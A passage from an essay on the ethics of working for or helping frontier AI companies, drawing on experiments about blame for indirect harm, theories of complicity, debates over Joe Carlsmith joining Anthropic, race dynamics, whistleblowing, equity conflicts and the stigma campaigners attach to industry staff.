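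*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011) reports an experiment that gave the go-between less freedom than Bartling and Fischbacher's did. One player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to a third person, at a price the seller alone set. A fourth person could then reduce the first player's earnings. If the seller charged the full $10, the buyer could share only at her own expense. Punishers took an average of $5.22 from players who kept the $10 and $4.30 from those who sold the right for $10. That is 18% less, compared with 69% less in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. The comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways, but the smaller reduction is what one would expect if people partly respond to how much real choice the second person has. The 18% reduction is harder to justify, since the poorer player was almost certain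 to get nothing either way.

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, tested whether people still judge indirect harm more leniently when they can compare it with direct harm. They described a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller company that raised it to $15. People who read only one version rated the first company's conduct 6.85 out of 10 for unethicality when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, although patients paid more in the second case. People who read both versions together thought that selling the rights was worse.

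The researchers then kept the final price at $9 in every version and varied what the first company knew and controlled. They had 518 people each read one version and another 43 rate all four.

| What the first company did | Rating from people who read one version | Rating from people who read all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
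| Sold it knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read one version were more lenient towards every indirect method, even when the first company had arranged everything by contract. People who compared all four were more lenient only when the company might not have known, or been able to control, what the buyer would do. Paharia and colleagues concluded that the leniency is a bias, except where acting indirectly suggests less knowledge or control. They conceded that comparing cases side by side isn't automatically the better way to judge. The sample of 43 people is also too small to rule out a small remaining difference. But their conclusion fits Blomberg's verdict that Stringer was fully to blame for a killing he left to Omar.

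A board editor does have less control than the drug company, because she can't make anybody apply or make an employer hire them. In another of Paharia and colleagues' experiments, people judged the sale more harshly if they had first considered that the company might be avoiding bad publicity. An editor who earns nothing from a hire, and believes the job will make AI safer, has no such motive. So she deserves part of the leniency she would get, but not on the grounds of ignorance, since she can often foresee that her listings will lead to hires.

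Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that shows how easily the editor could underestimate her part. It assigns each person their share of the total rise in the probability of the bad outcome, and it predicted punishment better than the alternatives they tested. In the example of the 1,000 readers, suppose the bad outcome is that one particular reader, who would not otherwise have applied, gets the job. The listing raises the chance of this from zero to 1 in 1,000. His application raises it to 1 in 10, since the company hires one of the ten applicants like him, and the company's decision makes it certain. The editor's share is 0.1%, the reader's 9.9% and the company's 90%.

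Suppose an editor publishes a job listing to 1,000 readers, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of applying because of it and being hired. The probability that the company hires at least one person who would not otherwise have applied is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without the listing it would be zero, so if her share of responsibility is measured by how much she raised the probability, it is about 63%. This is fairer than measuring her share for each reader separately, because she chose to address everybody at once and could foresee the result for the group much better than for any one reader. Pointing to each reader's free choice is therefore a weak defence for an editor with a large audience.

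People also give less credit to those who do good through others. Coffman found that rewards for charitable giving fell when people paid more attention to the intermediary. If a job board's listing brought in the researcher who found a fatal flaw before a release, the board's editor would probably get less praise than she deserved.

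## When contributing can be justified, and what is owed afterwards

A person can knowingly help a wrongdoer and still be right to do so. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* begins with a young soldier asking Lepora, who was working as a doctor in a poor, war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when he committed rape. She said yes, because his victims would at least be less likely to suffer infection and unwanted pregnancy. But she worried that her answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

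Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as wrong *pro tanto*, which means that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Whether the act was right on balance depends on how its harm compares with the harm of the helper's alternatives. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the German war effort while protecting about 1,200 Jews from the Holocaust. He was complicit, but he could not have avoided complicity without abandoning those people.

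They don't call such help innocent, however. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that they think a helper should admit that a lesser evil is an evil, and not deny any wrongdoing because her intentions were pure. A helper who admits it has "a case to answer" and must keep checking whether her justification still holds. Schindler's justification would have lapsed if he had kept supplying the army after he stopped protecting anyone.

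Hugo Slim, who reviewed the book, expected some readers to find this too consequentialist, since many people think nobody should work for certain regimes or industries at all. The abstract allows complicity if it is "the only way to achieve some greater good", which is a stricter condition than a comparison of harms. Few people at AI companies could meet it, because most could do useful work somewhere else.

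### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write the specification of how its model Claude should behave. He had spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. His long explanation is the fullest insider account of why someone who fears AI might go to work for a company that builds it.

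He conceded most of what the critics say. He thought there was a double-digit chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might cause this or play an important part in it. In his view, nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have less powerful AI systems solve the problem in time. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits justified the risk, and he thought no private company should be in a position to impose it.

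Carlsmith nevertheless judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models, set an example for its rivals and give governments credible evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and wary of hopes that depended on Anthropic doing good things at great cost to its business.

He also argued that a person's own work can be good even if the institution is harmful. He wrote that a new employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one will usually do harm. But he knew people working on AI safety at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there.

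Even if such work has good results, it may break a moral rule that doesn't depend on results. Carlsmith raised this question without trying to settle it, relying instead on a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knew were acting rightly. If the intuition is reliable, he said, the harmfulness of an institution isn't enough to show that nobody should work there. This is a sound reply to a blanket prohibition, which a single acceptable case refutes. But it doesn't show that any other case is acceptable, so a researcher who makes models more powerful could not rely on it.

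One reader objected that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had said he was unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he declined to explain his thinking, so readers can't check the comparison that Lepora and Goodin would consider decisive. He did say he wouldn't leave everything to campaigners, because restraint provides time that somebody has to use to learn how to make the systems safe.

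Others in the AI safety movement hold that nobody should do work that speeds up AI while no company has a credible safety plan. They also distrust the companies' own safety research, and advise engineers to join independent evaluators, government institutes or policy groups instead. Their argument is persuasive about capabilities work and about safety work that outsiders could do equally well. It is less persuasive about jobs like Carlsmith's, because a company that is going to release a model anyway will write a specification for it, and only insiders can do that.

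### Whether insiders change the company

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people like Carlsmith are wrong about who will change whom. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argued that one idealist can't influence a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. "The influence goes entirely the other way", she wrote. She had thought it worthwhile to get safety-minded people into OpenAI in 2016, but not after ChatGPT's success. She thinks the main harm is that people stop speaking out about the danger if they work at these companies, hope to work there or have friends there.

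Elmore's opponents replied that insiders can do well-funded safety research, warn governments and influence colleagues. One reader who took no side on her conclusion pointed out that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, and they can't all be right. The reader suggested precautions for people who join anyway, such as living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company, and announcing in advance what would make them leave.

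Later events have partly contradicted Elmore. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of its researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped to move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it took these positions because the technology is advancing so quickly, and political pressure was growing too, so it is uncertain how much the researchers contributed. Curi attributes their influence to how hard it is for the companies to replace their best researchers, so Elmore may still be right about people who are easier to replace.

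A reader asked Elmore whether less careful people would take the jobs if the worried staff left. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies, because the worried staff weren't helping. But if that is true, leaving doesn't slow the companies down either, and the case for leaving depends on what people do afterwards. Elmore accepted this, and thought that people who left could contribute to public pressure and regulation.

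### "Another company will build it"

Carlsmith thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* discusses the more general question of whether to do a lesser evil to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. Carlsmith warned that people can misuse the argument that somebody else might build it, for example if they really just want to be part of the action.

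The argument depends on several assumptions. Suppose a company believes that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it builds the first superintelligence and a 30% chance if a rival does, and that it has a one in three chance of being first. If it stays in the race, the risk is

1/3 × 15% + 2/3 × 30% = 25%

and if it drops out, the risk is 30%. Staying seems to cut the risk by five percentage points. But the company's presence may also make everybody hurry. If that raises both of the original figures by a quarter, the total becomes about 31%, and staying makes things worse. With these numbers, the argument fails if the extra competition raises the risks by more than a fifth.

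The calculation also assumes that rivals and governments would carry on as before if the company withdrew. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might kill everyone, politicians would notice and other companies would see that coordination might be possible. A commenter answered that people would dismiss the closure as an excuse for a failing business unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, said that in uncertain cases his decision would depend on whether a pause would prompt regulation or only ridicule.

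Every competitor can use the argument at once. Three companies may each believe they are the careful one with the 15% risk, but at most one of them can be the most careful. If all three are equally careless, each can persuade itself to join a race that none of them wanted. A company's confidence in its own caution is therefore poor evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, who are probably just as confident. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company wanted a "race to the top on safety". It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

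Governments use the argument too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Some decision theorists think that each side should hold back if the other reasons in the same way, because they will probably reach the same decision. On this view, Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants every company to follow.

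Carlsmith replied that some competitors, judging by their stated beliefs and intentions, would keep going even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their decisions don't mirror Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for them. This is a good answer for those competitors, but it doesn't apply to companies whose leaders share Anthropic's fears. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, signed the same appeal for ways to slow down as Anthropic's chief executive.

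A company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe would want to hold back if its rivals did, so for that company the race isn't really a prisoner's dilemma. It races only because it doesn't trust them to hold back. It needs a way to verify that they are holding back, and it should be working hard to create one. A company can't defend racing by saying its rivals force it to if it also lobbies against the rules that would restrain them all.

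### People with less to offer

Carlsmith could point to work that might make the models safer. The payroll administrator has no such defence, because paying the staff strengthens whatever the company is doing. She can therefore justify her work by its results only if the company as a whole does more good than harm. But her contribution is slight, so she needs little justification, and an ordinary wage may be enough.

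The tooling engineer contributes far more and needs a better reason. If he spends one day a week on a safety check and four days speeding up training runs, the one day has to do more good than the four days do harm. He might add, as defenders of the 80,000 Hours job board do, that a replacement would care less. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges staff to quit, made that argument despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. The commenter thought humanity would be better off with worried people in the companies, so that many of them could one day press for a pause together. An engineer who relies on this argument is justified only if he would join them. He should decide now what would make him do so, because he can always find a reason to wait another year.

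The job-board editor can judge each of a company's vacancies separately, so she doesn't need to justify helping the company in general. She can list a job protecting the models from theft and leave out one that makes them more powerful. An engineer may have to do some harmful work to keep a job in which he can do good. The editor doesn't work for the company and loses no influence by refusing to list a harmful job, so she can't claim that she had to list it.

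### Speaking up, refusing and leaving

Even a payroll administrator should do some modest reading, and a contributor who is still worried afterwards may have a duty to say so. Business ethicists base the duty to report wrongdoing on different grounds. Richard De George helped develop the view that employees should disclose wrongdoing to prevent harm, while Michael Davis thinks they should do so to avoid being complicit themselves. If an administrator knows that nobody will listen, De George's account requires little of her, but Davis's may still require her to speak.

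Davis's account explains why silence can be wrong even when a warning would fail. But it is too demanding if it requires someone with children and no savings to give up her job for a warning that will be ignored. One proposal in the literature on whistleblowing is to expect more of people with more social privilege, who can better survive the consequences. The duty should also be stronger for people with better evidence. Companies tend to restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, so a senior researcher will often have more evidence and more savings than a clerk.

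Speaking up can have serious consequences. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It isn't clear what they shared, so it would be premature to call them whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California law generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but doesn't protect those who go to private groups or the press.

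After Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his warning gave no examples of wrongdoing that regulators could act on, though she thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak. Her complaint is reasonable, but an employee who publishes specific evidence can lose her job without any legal protection. An administrator with proof that executives hid a failed safety test should therefore take it to a regulator, where she can give specifics with legal protection. For someone with only a general worry, telling a manager or signing an open letter is usually enough.

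Refusing a particular task is often a smaller sacrifice than leaving and can achieve more. The tooling engineer could decline to prepare the scheduler for a training run that the safety team hasn't reviewed. His manager might give the job to a colleague, but would first have to hear why he refused. If ten engineers refused together, the company might have no one to give it to. The appeal to quit also suggested strikes and a union. Commenters answered that a strike now would just get people fired, though one might work in a year or two, and that a union might put pay ahead of safety. Researchers who are hard to replace are best placed to test these objections.

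A person should leave if her work does harm that she can't justify and she can't change the work. Leaving may not reduce the harm much, but that weakens only one of the reasons to go, as George's case showed. Leaving is hardest for people with little money, and someone who has to stay for a while can look for another job or move to less harmful work within the company. Lepora and Goodin consider an engineer complicit if she gives in to a threat of dismissal, though less to blame because she lacked a free choice.

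### The dispute over equity

Many employees receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to buy them. A commenter on Carlsmith's announcement asked why he was comfortable taking equity. His job might lead him to conclude that it was unsafe to train a model further or release it, and he would then lose a great deal of money if the company listened.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He said he was accepting his shares for now because he could donate much of the money, and because it would give him freedom, help his family and let him fund his own projects. He noted that a cash salary can also bias people, since they may not want to risk losing it by annoying their employer. He said he would keep thinking about the question, and might give up the equity if his role or the situation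 changed.

Another Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that his equity affected him much, saying he almost never thought about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That is true, and it matters especially for safety evaluators, because other people have to trust their judgement. The employee answered that other pressures on his judgement were much stronger, which is a reason to guard against those as well.

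Promising the money to charity doesn't remove the conflict. According to the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an employee has $4 million in shares and pledges $2 million of them. With the company's $6 million, charities would receive $8 million. If the share price halves, she loses $1 million on the shares she kept, and the charities lose $4 million if the company's contribution falls with the price. She may want the price to stay high just as much as if she had kept all her shares, though for less selfish reasons.

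Carlsmith considered having companies pay everyone, or only the safety staff, in cash at the same overall level. He also considered expecting safety staff to give up their equity without compensation, but that would make safety jobs pay less than capabilities jobs and might drive good candidates away. Paying safety evaluators in cash of equal value is the best of these rules, because it removes the largest bias where it does the most damage and requires no sacrifice.

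Giving up equity can also make a warning more credible. According to Mills, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have been entitled to his shares. He still has shares in OpenAI, though his warning criticised that company as well. Inside a company, an employee who keeps her shares may sometimes be more persuasive, because she can tell her colleagues that she would lose money too.

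A payroll administrator makes no safety decisions, so her shares can't distort them. The shares might still discourage her from reporting a hidden test failure. If she believes the company is doing wrong, she also has a reason not to profit from it, but she can address that by giving the proceeds away.

### Repairing harm

People can owe something even when they were right to act. An engineer who was justified in working at an AI company may owe something to people its systems later harm, just as Kutz's picnicker may owe the gardener an apology for his friend's blanket.

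The duty to repair harm covers smaller harms and the time before a larger one, because nobody would be left to repair anything after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The company should pay for damage its systems do, because it made the decisions and has the money. Its staff can help in ways that payment can't replace, such as preserving records, telling investigators what happened and correcting public statements they know to be false. Those who earned a lot from the work should give more back than a clerk on an ordinary wage.

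People who leave can try to reduce the danger they helped to create. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. People can also do this without campaigning. A former scheduler engineer could help a regulator work out how to detect large training runs, and a job-board editor could tell the people she sent to a company what she has since learned about it.

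### Moral stigma

Elmore responded to Carlsmith's announcement with "Sellout" and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope", a comforting rationalisation, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her. The interviewer had felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding, but found that her severity helped him examine his own view. She has also called people at AI companies henchmen and said she won't be friends with them but will help anyone who wants to leave.

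Stigma against everyone at AI companies is unfair because it treats a cleaner, a safety researcher and a chief executive alike, although they differ greatly in what they contribute, know and could change. It also treats people who honestly doubt the danger as if they had knowingly accepted it. Criticizing particular conduct is much easier to defend. It is fair to blame an executive who breaks a safety promise, or a senior researcher who privately expects disaster but publicly denies the risk.

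Whether stigma works is less clear. It could make some people unwilling to take the jobs, which would slow the companies a little. But the people most likely to care what AI safety campaigners think of them already worry about the danger. If they leave and others don't, the companies will have fewer employees willing to object. Stigma could also discourage insiders from confiding in campaigners. Commenters on the appeal to quit thought that accusing people of lying to themselves is irritating and often mistaken.

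Campaigners also have to consider how their followers might react. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The attack is a reason to avoid describing AI companies' employees as enemies, though it doesn't make moral criticism of the companies illegitimate. Refusing to work for a company, and explaining why to friends who do, expresses the same disapproval without the risk of encouraging violence.
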